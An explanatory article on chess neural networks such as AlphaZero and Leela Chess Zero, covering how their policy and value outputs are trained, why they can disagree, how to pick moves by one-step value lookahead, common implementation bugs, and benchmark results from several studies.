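# Choosing moves by one-step value lookahead, and when a game network's policy and value outputs disagree

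## What the policy and value outputs predict

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) are chess programs that learned the game by playing against themselves. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero in 2017. Leela is an open-source project that follows the same design. Each program is built around a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives every legal move a probability. The value output predicts the result of the game, either as one number between −1 (the player to move loses) and +1 (the player to move wins), or as separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

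Both programs normally feed these outputs into a search through possible continuations, but there are also two ways to choose a move without search. The first is to take the move with the highest policy probability. The second is one-step lookahead, which uses the value output to evaluate the position after each legal move and selects the move that leads to the lowest value for the opponent.

The two methods sometimes pick different moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) includes a position in which the player to move can force checkmate in two moves, but Leela's policy output gives the mating move a probability of 5.8 percent and ranks another move first. The position is a puzzle, meaning it has one clearly best line, and researchers use puzzles to test whether a player finds that line. The paper also collects 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's policy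 ranks a wrong move first. In 97 percent of them, the same network's value output scores the position after the solution above the position after the policy's choice. Which output a player should believe depends on what each one predicts, and neither quite predicts the best move.

### One body, two heads

Early versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used a policy network to select moves and a separate value network to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero merged the two into one network (DeepMind, 2017). In this network, a single stack of layers, called the body, processes the position, and two small sets of final layers, called the heads, turn the result into a policy and a value.

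In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained separate and combined policy and value networks on the same set of games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves and better at predicting results, and it raised the program's playing strength by around 600 Elo. (Elo ratings are computed from game results and are comparable only within one pool of players. A 200-point lead means roughly a 75 percent chance of winning.) Some of the gain came from more efficient computation, but they attributed the larger part to using one internal representation for both tasks.

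The Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied has a 15-layer transformer body with about 95 million parameters. It represents each of the 64 squares by a vector of 768 numbers, and its input includes the current position and the seven before it. The policy head computes a score for every pair of start and destination squares, drops the illegal moves, and converts the remaining scores into probabilities that sum to one. The value head compresses all 64 vectors into one summary of the board and outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Subtracting the loss probability from the win probability gives a number on AlphaZero's scale, so 50 percent win, 30 percent draw and 20 percent loss comes to 0.3. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela's newer networks, which keep the same two outputs.

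The policy and value outputs of such a network therefore share nearly all of their computation. When they lead to different moves, the reason can't simply be that two unrelated systems learned chess separately.

### How the search uses both outputs

The training targets for both heads come out of games that the program plays with search, so the search has to come first. It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of continuations from the current position, one position at a time. For every move in the tree it keeps three numbers:

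- P, the prior, is the probability that the policy head gave the move.
- n, the visit count, is how many times the search has gone down that move so far.
- Q is the average of all the values collected below that move, from the point of view of the player who makes it.

Each pass begins at the current position. At every position on the way down, the search follows the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

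where N is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position and c is a setting that controls how much the search explores. (In AlphaGo Zero c is a constant, while in Leela it grows slowly with the number of visits.) When the pass reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once. The policy head supplies priors for the new position's moves. The value travels back up the path and enters the average Q at every move along it, with its sign flipped at each step, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule get their exact score without the network. Once the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

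When the two outputs disagree, a low prior delays the search's first visit to a move, but the values found there can still draw most of the later visits to it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a position has only two legal moves, A with a prior of 0.94 and B with a prior of 0.06. Let c be 1.5, let every value below A be 0.10 and every value below B be 0.60, and count Q as zero for a move without visits. At first the search chooses A every time. A's exploration bonus shrinks as its visits accumulate, while B's grows with √N, and after 20 visits B's score (0.402) passes A's (0.400). The search then tries B, finds a value of 0.60, and keeps returning to it. By 800 visits, about nine in ten have gone to B. If B's prior had been 0.01, the search would have first tried it after about 190 visits instead of 20.

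### What training teaches each head

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started AlphaZero from random weights and had it play 44 million games of chess against itself, with 800 passes of search for each move. Each position from those games gives the network one training example with two labels. One label is π, the list of search probabilities for the moves, which comes from their shares of the visits. The other is z, the final result of the game for the player to move: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. If p is the network's list of move probabilities and v its value, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

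(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The last term penalizes large weights (this c is a different constant from the one in the search). The other two terms determine what the heads learn.

The squared error in the value term is smallest, on average, when v equals the mean of the results, so the value is an expected result. If positions of a certain kind end in a win 60 percent of the time, a draw 30 percent and a loss 10 percent, the best v is 0.5. A single number can't distinguish a certain draw from a position that each side wins half the time, since v is zero for both, but Leela's three probabilities can.

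In the policy term, π · log p means multiplying each move's search share by the logarithm of its policy probability and adding up the results. Suppose the search put 90 percent of its visits on one move and 10 percent on another. A 50/50 policy has a loss of 0.69, and a 90/10 policy has a loss of 0.33, the lowest possible. A 99/1 policy has a loss of 0.47 because it is overconfident in the right move. The policy head therefore learns to predict how a search would divide its visits.

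That division depends on how long the search ran, the priors it started from, and deliberate noise, so it isn't a set of odds on which move is best. In self-play, the program mixes random numbers into the priors of the current position so that unlikely moves get some visits (in AlphaGo Zero, the noise makes up a quarter of the mix). In the invented case above, training on that position would push the policy's 0.06 for move B up towards 0.9. The network improves without a teacher because the search usually plays better than the raw policy, the policy learns to copy the search, and the next search starts from better priors.

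The policy label carries more information than the value label. Search produces a new set of shares for every position, while a game produces a single result that becomes the label for all its positions, with the sign set by whose turn it is. If White is winning on move 20 but blunders on move 40 and loses, the position on move 20 goes into the training data as a loss for White. Over millions of games such accidents average out, but the average still depends on how the program plays. Monroe and colleagues point out that neither head could predict its target perfectly, because Leela's self-play involves chance and many positions have several best moves.

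A position's value always depends on how the players are assumed to continue. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses the difference between the values under human play and best play. It trains a network on human games, so that the value head estimates the result if both sides keep playing like humans, and uses the engine Stockfish for the value under best play. A position with a winning combination that few people would find can be won under best play but lost under human play. AlphaZero's value is somewhere in between, since it is the value under very strong but imperfect play.

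For chess positions with at most six or seven pieces, we can compare any such estimate with the exact result, using an endgame tablebase. Programmers compute these tablebases by working backwards through every possible endgame. For all other positions, the best available reference is a stronger engine's evaluation, which is also an estimate.

### State value, action value and policy probability

Three quantities are easy to confuse because they all seem to measure how good a move is. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) distinguish them by training a separate network for each. Their labels come from Stockfish, but the same definitions apply to networks trained by self-play. Below, s is a position, a is a legal move, and s′ is the position after that move.

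| Quantity | Input | Meaning | How it picks a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| State value, V(s) | A position | Expected result for the player to move | Compare V(s′) across all legal moves and take the lowest, since the opponent moves next |
| Action value, Q(s, a) | A position and a move | Expected result for the player to move after playing a | Take the highest |
| Policy probability, P(s, a) | A position | In AlphaZero and Leela, the predicted share of search visits | Take the highest |

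If values were exact, Q(s, a) would equal −V(s′) on a scale from −1 to +1, and using action values would be equivalent to one-step lookahead. Learned values are approximate, so a network that takes the current position and a candidate move as input may make different errors from one that takes the position after the move. AlphaZero and Leela have no output for action values. Their search estimates Q by averaging state values from further down the tree.

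The table also shows why a policy probability can't be used as a value. If a position has two different checkmates in one move, both have an action value of +1, but the search may split its visits between them in almost any proportion. Policies of 50/50 and 95/5 are then equally sensible, so a winning move can have a probability of only 5 percent. In a hopeless position, every move has an action value near −1, but the probabilities must still sum to one, so the most stubborn defence may well get 90 percent even though it also loses.

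Ruoss and colleagues use a narrower target for their policy network. It learns to put all its probability on the move that Stockfish rates highest and none on a close second. A probability of 30 percent therefore means something different in their network than in Leela's, and the two are not directly comparable.

### Nothing in the loss ties the two outputs together

The AlphaZero loss has one term that compares v with z and another that compares p with π, but none that compares v with p. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) attribute what they call policy-value misalignment directly to this gap. Sharing a body and training on the same games encourages the two heads to be consistent, but training never penalises inconsistency between them.

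The paper's clearest example is a tic-tac-toe position where AlphaZero's policy picks a move that wins immediately, but its value output predicts a loss. Both outputs are for the same position, so they really do contradict each other, and the value is wrong.

Grupen and colleagues go on to define a measure that instead compares the choice of move at s with the values of the many positions s′ one move later. They convert those values into move probabilities, by giving each move a weight of e raised to its value, and then compute how far the program's policy after search diverges from those probabilities. The measure can show a gap even when the policy and the values agree completely about the best move. Values range from −1 to +1, so in a position with one winning move and 29 losing ones, perfect values would give the winning move a probability of only about 20 percent. A policy that correctly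 gives that move all the probability would count as badly misaligned. The measure is useful for comparing one trained network with another, but it doesn't show how often the outputs favour different moves.

### One-step lookahead reads a different position

Leela's mate in two differs from the tic-tac-toe example. The policy's 5.8 percent is computed from the puzzle position, while one-step lookahead compares values computed from the positions after each legal move, with the opponent to play. The value head can be accurate for those later positions while the policy head is wrong for the puzzle position, without the network giving conflicting answers for the same input.

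Sandmann and colleagues tested this by also reading the value head's output at the puzzle position. Across their 8,648 puzzles, it gave the player to move a mean win probability of 21.6 percent, and a draw was the most likely result. The mean rose to 75.6 percent after the solution move, so the value head, like the policy head, failed to detect the win before that move.

They also checked the readings for Bellman consistency, which means that a position's value matches the average of the values one move later, weighted by the policy's probability for each move. On these puzzles the weighted average of the win probabilities was 23.0 percent, close to the direct reading of 21.6 percent. The loss doesn't require this either, but the network learned it anyway, at least on average. This consistency makes the low reading look reasonable, because a player who follows the policy will seldom win if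 the policy seldom plays the winning move.

The value head is trained on the results of games played with search, though, and search does find these moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of the visits went to the solution. A game continued from there would nearly always include the winning move, and multiplying 93.1 percent by the 75.6 percent win probability after that move gives roughly 70 percent, whereas the value head gave 21.6 percent. The value head's estimate at the puzzle position is therefore far too low by the standard of its own training target, just as the policy head's is. Positions like these most likely never came up in training, which may be why neither head learned to handle them. The value head does much better one move later, after the sacrifice or check has been played, and one-step lookahead uses that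 later estimate.

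## How to choose a move by one-step lookahead

One-step lookahead needs a network with a value output, a program that implements the rules of chess, and a record of the game so far. It does not use the policy output. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, count it, along with taking the policy's top move, among the methods that play chess with almost no search.

### The procedure

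1. List the legal moves in the current position.
2. Play each move on a separate copy of the board. Update everything the network takes as input, including whose turn it is, the castling rights, the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the earlier positions of the game.
3. Check whether the move ends the game. Score checkmate as +1 and any draw by rule as 0, without using the network.
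4. Send all the other positions to the network in one batch and read the value output for each.
5. Convert each value to the side of the player who is choosing. The network's output is for the player to move, who is now the opponent, so swap the win and loss probabilities. If the output is a single number between −1 and +1, change its sign.
6. Turn the three probabilities into one score by subtracting the loss probability from the win probability.
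7. Play the move with the highest score, using a fixed rule to break ties.

The list in step 1 has to come from the rules, because training gives a value network no information about illegal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues let their action-value network choose among all 1,968 moves that their notation can express, its top choice was legal in only 0.5 percent of a sample of ordinary game positions. This result is expected, because training had never adjusted the network's outputs for illegal moves.

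Step 3 matters because the rules give the exact result of a finished game, which the network can only estimate. Miłosz and colleagues show an endgame with 24 legal moves, only one of which is checkmate. The policy of a recent Leela network gives 68.7 percent to the mate and 26.6 percent to a check that doesn't mate. A player who samples moves from that policy would miss the mate almost one time in three. One-step lookahead scores the mate by the rules, so no estimate from the network can beat it.

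For step 6, Miłosz and colleagues use a different score, the win probability plus half the draw probability, which runs from 0 to 1. On that scale the conversion in step 5 becomes 1 − v instead of a change of sign. Both scores always rank the moves in the same order, because the three probabilities sum to one and so

W + ½D = ½(1 + W − L)

Ranking moves by win probability alone can give a different order from ranking them by expected result. Suppose one move wins half the time and loses half the time, while another wins 40 percent of the time and draws otherwise. The first has the higher win probability, but the second has a much better expected result (0.4 against 0 on the scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win).

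### The two formulas

For a position s, a legal move a and the resulting position s′, one-step lookahead picks

a* = argmin V(s′), over all legal moves a

where argmin means "the move that gives the lowest value". Steps 5 to 7 do the same thing the other way round, by converting each value first and then taking the highest.

An action value is already from the mover's side, so the rule becomes

a* = argmax Q(s, a), over all legal moves a

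with no conversion.

Ruoss and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal intervals, or bins, and their networks output a probability for each bin. The value used in either formula is the average over the bins, weighted by these probabilities. On this scale, a value of 30 percent for the opponent means 70 percent for the mover.

### What it costs

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so one-step lookahead takes about 30 network evaluations, while the policy takes one. Choosing by action value takes just as many evaluations as lookahead in Ruoss and colleagues' design, because their network scores one move at a time.

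How long those evaluations take depends heavily on step 4. Ruoss and colleagues timed several players on 1,000 opening positions:

| Player | Policy only | One-step lookahead | Search with 400 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 4.5 ms | 127.1 ms | 293.1 ms |
| Leela | 4.3 ms | 116.8 ms | 116.1 ms |

For Leela, one-step lookahead took as long as a full search that could visit more than ten times as many positions. It was this slow because Ruoss and colleagues evaluated the moves one at a time, running a separate single-position search for each. Batching the positions wouldn't reduce the total arithmetic, but a graphics processor can evaluate them all at once, so the delay should be much closer to that of a single evaluation. The timings in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long a careful implementation would take.

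### A worked example

Puzzle OOaD1 from the chess site Lichess, which Sandmann and colleagues analyse in detail, illustrates the procedure. Black is to move and would be losing badly without a forced mate in two. The black queen captures on b1 with check (written Qxb1+), White recaptures, and a black rook gives mate on a1.

Black has 36 legal moves. None of them ends the game immediately, so step 3 doesn't settle any of them, and the network evaluates all 36 resulting positions. The table shows the results for five of the moves, converted to Black's point of view.

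| Move | Policy probability | Win | Draw | Loss | Score (win − loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxb1+ (queen sacrifice) | 35.99% | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% | +0.991 |
| b5 (pawn advance) | 36.12% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% | −0.992 |
| Nd6 (knight retreat) | 5.41% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | −0.996 |
| R2a4 (rook move) | 2.28% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 99.5% | −0.993 |
| Qxb2+ (queen takes pawn) | 0.29% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | −1.000 |

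The policy ranks the pawn advance first by 0.13 percentage points. One-step lookahead chooses the sacrifice by nearly 100 percentage points. After any of the other 35 moves, the value output gives Black at most a 0.2 percent chance of winning.

The policy rates the two moves almost equally, although the sacrifice wins by force and b5 loses. Apart from the sacrifice, the policy's ranking is sensible, since the value output and Stockfish also rate b5 as the best of the remaining moves, even though Stockfish puts White about four pawns ahead after it.

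The lookahead stops right after the queen takes on b1, with White to move. It doesn't reach the mate, so it relies on the value output to score the position as lost for White. On Black's next turn the procedure runs again. The rook move to a1 now ends the game, so its score of +1 comes from the rules and the network isn't needed.

At the puzzle position itself, the value output gives Black only an 8.3 percent chance of winning and an 81.1 percent chance of losing, compared with a 99.3 percent chance of winning after the sacrifice. The chance that the policy misses the sacrifice explains only part of this gap. The policy gives the sacrifice a probability of 35.99 percent, so the policy-weighted average of the win probabilities one move later is about 36 percent, more than four times the estimate at the puzzle position. Sandmann and colleagues found Bellman consistency on average across their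 puzzles, but it clearly fails in this one.

The 8.3 percent is irrelevant to choosing a move because it would be the same for every candidate. It would be a mistake to reject the sacrifice because 99.3 percent looks implausible next to 8.3 percent.

### Values from the wrong side

A program that skips the conversion in step 5 picks the move that is best for the opponent. In OOaD1, White's score after the sacrifice is −0.991, the lowest of all 36, so the program would rank the winning move last. It would instead choose a move such as Qxb2+, which loses the queen for a pawn.

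A program with this fault keeps playing terrible moves. If step 3 works properly, though, it still delivers checkmate whenever it has mate in one, because that score comes from the rules and already has the right sign. A program that gives away pieces all game but never misses a mate in one probably has this bug.

A subtler version of this error affects only one colour. Suppose the network gives the value for the player to move, but the program treats it as the value for White. When Black is choosing, White is to move in the resulting positions, so the value is White's, as the program assumes, and Black plays normally. When White is choosing, the value is Black's, so White picks the move the network rates best for Black. Testing the program with both colours exposes the error immediately.

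The same error is easy to make when combining values from different sources. Sandmann and colleagues used evaluation terms from an older version of Stockfish. These terms are always from White's point of view, so the researchers had to change their sign whenever Black was to move. With action values, a programmer can make the opposite mistake by converting numbers that are already from the mover's point of view.

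### Missing history and repetition draws

A game of chess is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so the result of a move can depend on earlier positions. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues take as input a FEN, a standard text description of the current position. A FEN includes a counter for the fifty-move rule (a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move), but no earlier positions. The networks therefore give identical values to two positions with identical FENs, even if one of them is occurring for the third time.

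The typical symptom is a player with a large advantage who shuffles a piece back and forth until the game ends in a draw. The network evaluates the repeated position as winning each time, which would be correct if the position were new.

Ruoss and colleagues work around this by checking whether a candidate move would cause a third repetition. If so, they replace the network's estimate for that move with 50 percent, so a player who is winning will avoid the draw and a player who is losing will take it. This amounts to applying step 3 properly, using the full record of the game. But the check covers only draws that the player's own move would complete. A move that lets the opponent force a repetition a few moves later still gets the network's uncorrected value.

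Leela's input includes the last eight positions, including the current one, each with a marker for whether it was a repetition. The markers are necessary because the shortest threefold repetition takes eight single moves, four by each player. When the position appears for the third time, its first appearance has just dropped out of the input, and only the marker on the second appearance shows that there was an earlier one.

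One-step lookahead must update this history for every candidate move. The position after the move becomes the newest entry, the current position moves back one place, and the oldest entry drops out. If a program supplies only the new board, Leela fills the empty places with copies of it. The network still produces a value, but from a different input than it would get in a real game. Sandmann and colleagues avoided this problem by downloading the game each puzzle came from and replaying it up to the puzzle.

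An incorrect history can do more damage than a missing one. The notes published with *ChessMamba v2*, a chess network on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describe a repetition counter that started at zero in the training data but at one in the playing program. The program therefore marked nearly every new position as a repetition. Under 1 percent of the training positions had that mark, and many of those were drawish. Changing only the mark on 600 real positions moved the value towards a draw in 67 percent of them, with an average shift of 0.055.

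A shift of that size won't make a winning position look lost, and an engine with this bug can still play reasonable chess. If every value shrank towards zero by the same proportion, the ranking of the moves wouldn't change. But when the best moves have close values, an uneven shift of a few hundredths can put a weaker move first. Since the games may look normal, a better test is to run the same positions through the training code and the playing code and check that the network's inputs are identical.

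### Ties among winning moves

Even a correct implementation can fail to win from a winning position. Ruoss and colleagues give an example in which their smallest network could force mate in three with a knight move but played a different knight move that forced mate in five. Both moves win, but a player that keeps choosing the slower win may never deliver checkmate.

The cause lies in how they made their training labels. Stockfish normally scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and they convert that score c into a win percentage with the formula

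win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c))

An advantage of five pawns becomes about 86 percent, and ten pawns about 97.5 percent. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, so the formula doesn't apply. Ruoss and colleagues label all such cases 100 percent.

That label is correct about the result, since a forced mate wins whether it takes three moves or thirty, but it doesn't record how long the mate takes. Training pushes the network towards the same output for every forced mate, so the small differences that remain in its estimates are mostly error. When several moves win by force, choosing the highest value means picking the one with the most favourable error.

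The bins widen the problem by grouping a very large material advantage with mate on the next move. Each bin covers about 0.78 percentage points, and the top one starts at about 99.2 percent, which corresponds to an advantage of a little over 13 pawns. Labelling a mate in three as 99.9 percent and a mate in five as 99.8 percent wouldn't help, because both would fall into the top bin.

The player also has no memory of its plan, so it may start one winning line, switch to another on the next move, and then switch back. Each extra move adds a chance of repeating the position, reaching the fifty-move limit or making a real mistake. The result is aimless play in completely won positions, mostly against opponents who don't resign. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this as one reason their player was rated lower against other programs than against people, who tend to resign when they are clearly lost.

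Their workaround uses Stockfish when the network's five best moves all score above 99 percent. If Stockfish confirms that all five are winning, the player takes the one Stockfish ranks highest. This gives the player a consistent plan, but a search engine is choosing the move in those positions. Because Stockfish is used only in positions that are already winning, it can't explain how the player reached them, though it deserves some of the credit for converting them. The rule also doesn't cover positions with only two or three winning moves, which can tie as well.

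AlphaZero's value output has a similar weakness, because a win counts as +1 however long it takes. The ties may be less exact, since its training labels come from played games, and a player has more chances to spoil a long win. Leela has a third output that estimates how many moves remain, which its search can use to prefer shorter wins. A one-step player could use the same estimate to break ties, by choosing the shortest predicted game among all moves whose win probability is close to 100 percent. An immediate checkmate should still rank first, because another move's predicted win probability can round to exactly 100 percent and tie with it.

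## How often one-step lookahead picks the right move

How well a bug-free lookahead player chooses moves depends entirely on the values it compares. With the best network so far, it handles tactics well. In May 2026, Monroe and colleagues reported that one-step lookahead solved 97.2 percent of a standard puzzle set, compared with 93.5 percent for the same network's policy output. Its performance in ordinary positions is harder to judge, because the main studies don't report how often AlphaZero or Leela finds the best move in them, and the same two players can rank in opposite orders depending on which of the reported measures is used.

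### Measuring the quality of moves

One way to measure this is to count how often a player chooses a strong engine's top move. Ruoss and colleagues did this with Stockfish on about 62,000 positions from 1,000 Lichess games. The measure counts all other moves as equally wrong, whether they are almost as good or lose the queen. It also counts some equally good moves as errors, because when several moves tied for the highest value, the researchers arbitrarily picked one as correct. Some of Stockfish's top moves must also be mistakes, since it had only 50 milliseconds to evaluate each move. When it had 1.5 seconds to divide among all the moves, its rating was more than 200 Elo higher.

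Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, uses the player's ranking of all the legal moves instead of just its first choice. For every pair of moves, it checks whether the player and Stockfish put them in the same order. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. A position with 30 legal moves has 435 pairs. A player that gets the whole ranking right except for swapping the top two moves has a τ of 0.995 and never plays the best move. A player that always puts the best move first and orders the rest at random averages only 0.067, yet plays perfectly. A low τ is therefore compatible with strong play. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the same study, includes a network that chose Stockfish's move in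 69.4 percent of positions with a τ of just 0.300.

Puzzle accuracy is the share of puzzles in which the player finds every move of the solution, so the failure rate per puzzle is higher than the error rate per move. Miłosz and colleagues tested the policy of a recent Leela network on 100,000 Lichess puzzles, which contain 231,739 positions where the solver has to move. The policy chose a wrong move in 3.0 percent of those positions but failed 6.15 percent of the puzzles.

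A single puzzle score also depends on the mix of easy and hard puzzles. The same policy solved 93.9 percent overall but only 60.0 percent of puzzles with a difficulty rating of 2400 or more. On forced mates, it solved 99.9 percent of mates in one, 92.6 percent of mates in three and 58.0 percent of mates in five.

Elo measures playing strength across everything that decides games, including quiet positions and converting winning endgames. But a rating doesn't show which moves were mistakes, and a player can choose good moves nearly all the time and still have a mediocre rating. When strong human players reviewed games by Ruoss and colleagues' network, they found that most of its losses to other programs resulted from a single tactical blunder.

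The value lost per move would fill some of these gaps. It is the difference

loss = Q(s, best move) − Q(s, move played)

where both values come from a strong reference engine. Suppose one player finds the best move 60 times in 100 and loses one percentage point of winning chances each other time. A second player finds it 90 times but loses 50 points on each of the other ten. The second has much better agreement with the engine, yet loses an average of 5 points per move against 0.4 for the first.

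The average value lost per move depends on the scale. With Ruoss and colleagues' conversion from pawns to win percentage, losing half a pawn lowers the win percentage by 4.6 points in a level position but only 0.5 points with a ten-pawn advantage. An average can also hide a serious mistake, since one 50-point blunder in 100 moves gives the same average as 100 half-point losses. Neither Ruoss and colleagues nor Monroe and colleagues report value lost per move, but it could be calculated from the 2024 study's published data, which include Stockfish's value for every legal move.

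### Policy, lookahead and search in the 2024 tournament

To train their own networks, Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish 16 to label every distinct position and every legal move in it. The labeling produced 15.3 billion action values and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They compared the resulting networks with AlphaZero and Leela, which did not use these labels.

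AlphaZero and Leela each played in three forms: the policy alone, one-step lookahead with the value, and the normal search with 400 passes. The AlphaZero network dated from 2020 and had 27.6 million parameters. The Leela network, called T82, was the largest on the project's website at the time. Each pair of the eleven players played 400 games from a range of standard openings, for a total of 22,000 games. All eleven also tried the same 10,000 Lichess puzzles, with difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867.

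| Player | Evaluations per move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1 | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, one-step lookahead | about 30 | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, search | up to 400 | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 1 | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, one-step lookahead | about 30 | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, search | up to 400 | 2858 | 99.6% |

Lookahead rated 215 Elo higher than the policy for AlphaZero and 126 Elo higher for Leela. In a direct match, it would be expected to score a little over three-quarters of the points for AlphaZero and about two-thirds for Leela. Each player's margin of error is 25 Elo or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps.

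Search was again much stronger, especially in Elo. Lookahead achieved about two-thirds of search's improvement in puzzle accuracy for both programs, but only 31 percent of its improvement in Elo for AlphaZero and 22 percent for Leela. Part of this difference comes from the ceiling on puzzle scores, since Leela's search had only 0.4 percent left to gain. Part is probably that a puzzle tests a single tactical idea, while a game also includes dozens of quiet decisions in which seeing one move ahead helps less.

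Other players in the tournament show that puzzle accuracy tracks playing strength only loosely. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, which chooses moves by action value, had an Elo of 2299, almost identical to that of Leela's policy, but it solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, compared with 88.6 percent for Leela's policy. AlphaZero with search solved nearly the same share as Ruoss and colleagues' network but was rated 171 points higher.

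### State values, action values and imitation

The results for AlphaZero and Leela don't show why lookahead did better, because each network's two outputs learn from different labels. Ruoss and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained three networks with 9 million parameters and the same basic design on Stockfish's labels for the same one million games. One predicted state values, another predicted action values, and the third, a policy network, imitated Stockfish's best moves.

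| Training target | Training examples | Best-move agreement | Kendall's τ | Puzzles solved | Elo relative to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 1.6 billion | 63.0% | 0.259 | 83.3% | +492 |
| State value | 55 million | 58.5% | 0.215 | 77.5% | +257 |
| Best move (imitation) | 55 million | 56.7% | 0.116 | 65.7% | 0 |

The action-value network came out well ahead, but it had about 30 times as many training examples, since each position has one state value but an action value for every legal move. To correct for this, the researchers retrained all three networks on 40 million examples each. The state-value player then finished 264 Elo above imitation and the action-value player 252 above it, well within the margin of error of each other. For the same number of labels, evaluating the position after a move works about as well as evaluating the current position together with the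 move. Action values still have a practical advantage when an engine can label every move, because the same games supply more training data.

Imitation did worst in both runs, and a shortage of examples can't be the reason. Ruoss and colleagues' main hypothesis is that its labels contain less information, since a best-move label doesn't record whether the second-best move was almost as good or lost a rook. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this. The policies of AlphaZero and Leela do learn from a full distribution, the search shares, and they trailed lookahead by less than 257 Elo. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis because the networks, labels and opponents were all different.

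The table also gives the best available estimate of how often one-step lookahead agrees with a strong engine in ordinary positions: 58.5 percent for this small network. The imitation player's agreement rate was less than two percentage points lower, yet it was 257 Elo weaker. The two players must therefore differ mainly in how much value they lose when they disagree with the engine. This makes sense because training on state values penalises a network for rating a losing position as equal, while an imitation network never learns how bad a rejected move is. Comparing the value each player loses per move would test this directly.

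### A case where lookahead loses

Choosing moves by state value isn't always the best of the three methods, even when the network is trained on Stockfish's labels. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the three-way comparison with networks of about 7 million parameters and much less training data. They used the same 10,000 puzzles and again played 400 games between each pair of players.

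| Player | Elo, 10,000 training games | Puzzles | Elo, 100,000 training games | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1075 | 3.95% | 1467 | 20.83% |
| State value, one-step lookahead | 1028 | 12.20% | 1078 | 17.42% |
| Action value | 1294 | 12.74% | 1521 | 24.25% |
| Search with 100 passes | 1186 | 6.85% | 1469 | 20.71% |

With 10,000 training games, lookahead solved three times as many puzzles as imitation but was rated 47 points lower. With 100,000 games, it solved fewer puzzles than imitation and was rated 389 points lower. Imitation also agreed with Stockfish more often, in 36.6 percent of positions compared with 28.9 percent for lookahead.

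The search in the last row combined the imitation network's priors with the state-value network's estimates. With 100,000 games, it played no better than imitation alone. Search adds strength only if the values it averages are good enough to correct the priors, and these values apparently weren't.

A shortage of data doesn't fit the table very well as an explanation, although Ruoss and colleagues did train their state-value network on about eight times as many positions. Ten times more games raised imitation by 392 Elo and lookahead by only 50, so the trend was away from the result Ruoss and colleagues found with a million games. The two teams also trained their networks differently, and neither paper explains the reversal. The case does show that lookahead needs a good value network as well as access to the next position.

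### Searchless play in 2026

The 2024 networks are no longer the strongest. Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-parameter transformer on Leela's self-play games and compared it with an older convolutional Leela network of about the same size. They tested the policy and value outputs of both, along with the networks from the 2024 study. Each pair of players played 200 games, and the puzzles were the same 10,000 as before. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations per move, in billions.

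| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Leela transformer, policy | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| New Leela transformer, one-step lookahead | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Older Leela network, policy | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Older Leela network, one-step lookahead | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Largest 2024 network, action value | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 |

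Lookahead was stronger than the policy for both Leela networks, by 92 and 72 Elo, although the margins of error for the older network overlap slightly. Replacing the policy with lookahead also reduced the number of failed puzzles by a little under 60 percent in both networks. The 2024 results imply similar reductions of 59 percent for AlphaZero and 64 percent for Leela's T82. These are net figures, so lookahead may still fail some puzzles that the policy solves.

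Scores from the two studies aren't interchangeable, even on the same puzzles. Monroe and colleagues tested the 2024 networks themselves and got results between 1.2 and 2.7 points lower than Ruoss and colleagues had reported. They also warn that the puzzle set is close to saturation. A score of 97.2 percent leaves only about 280 of the 10,000 puzzles for distinguishing the best players.

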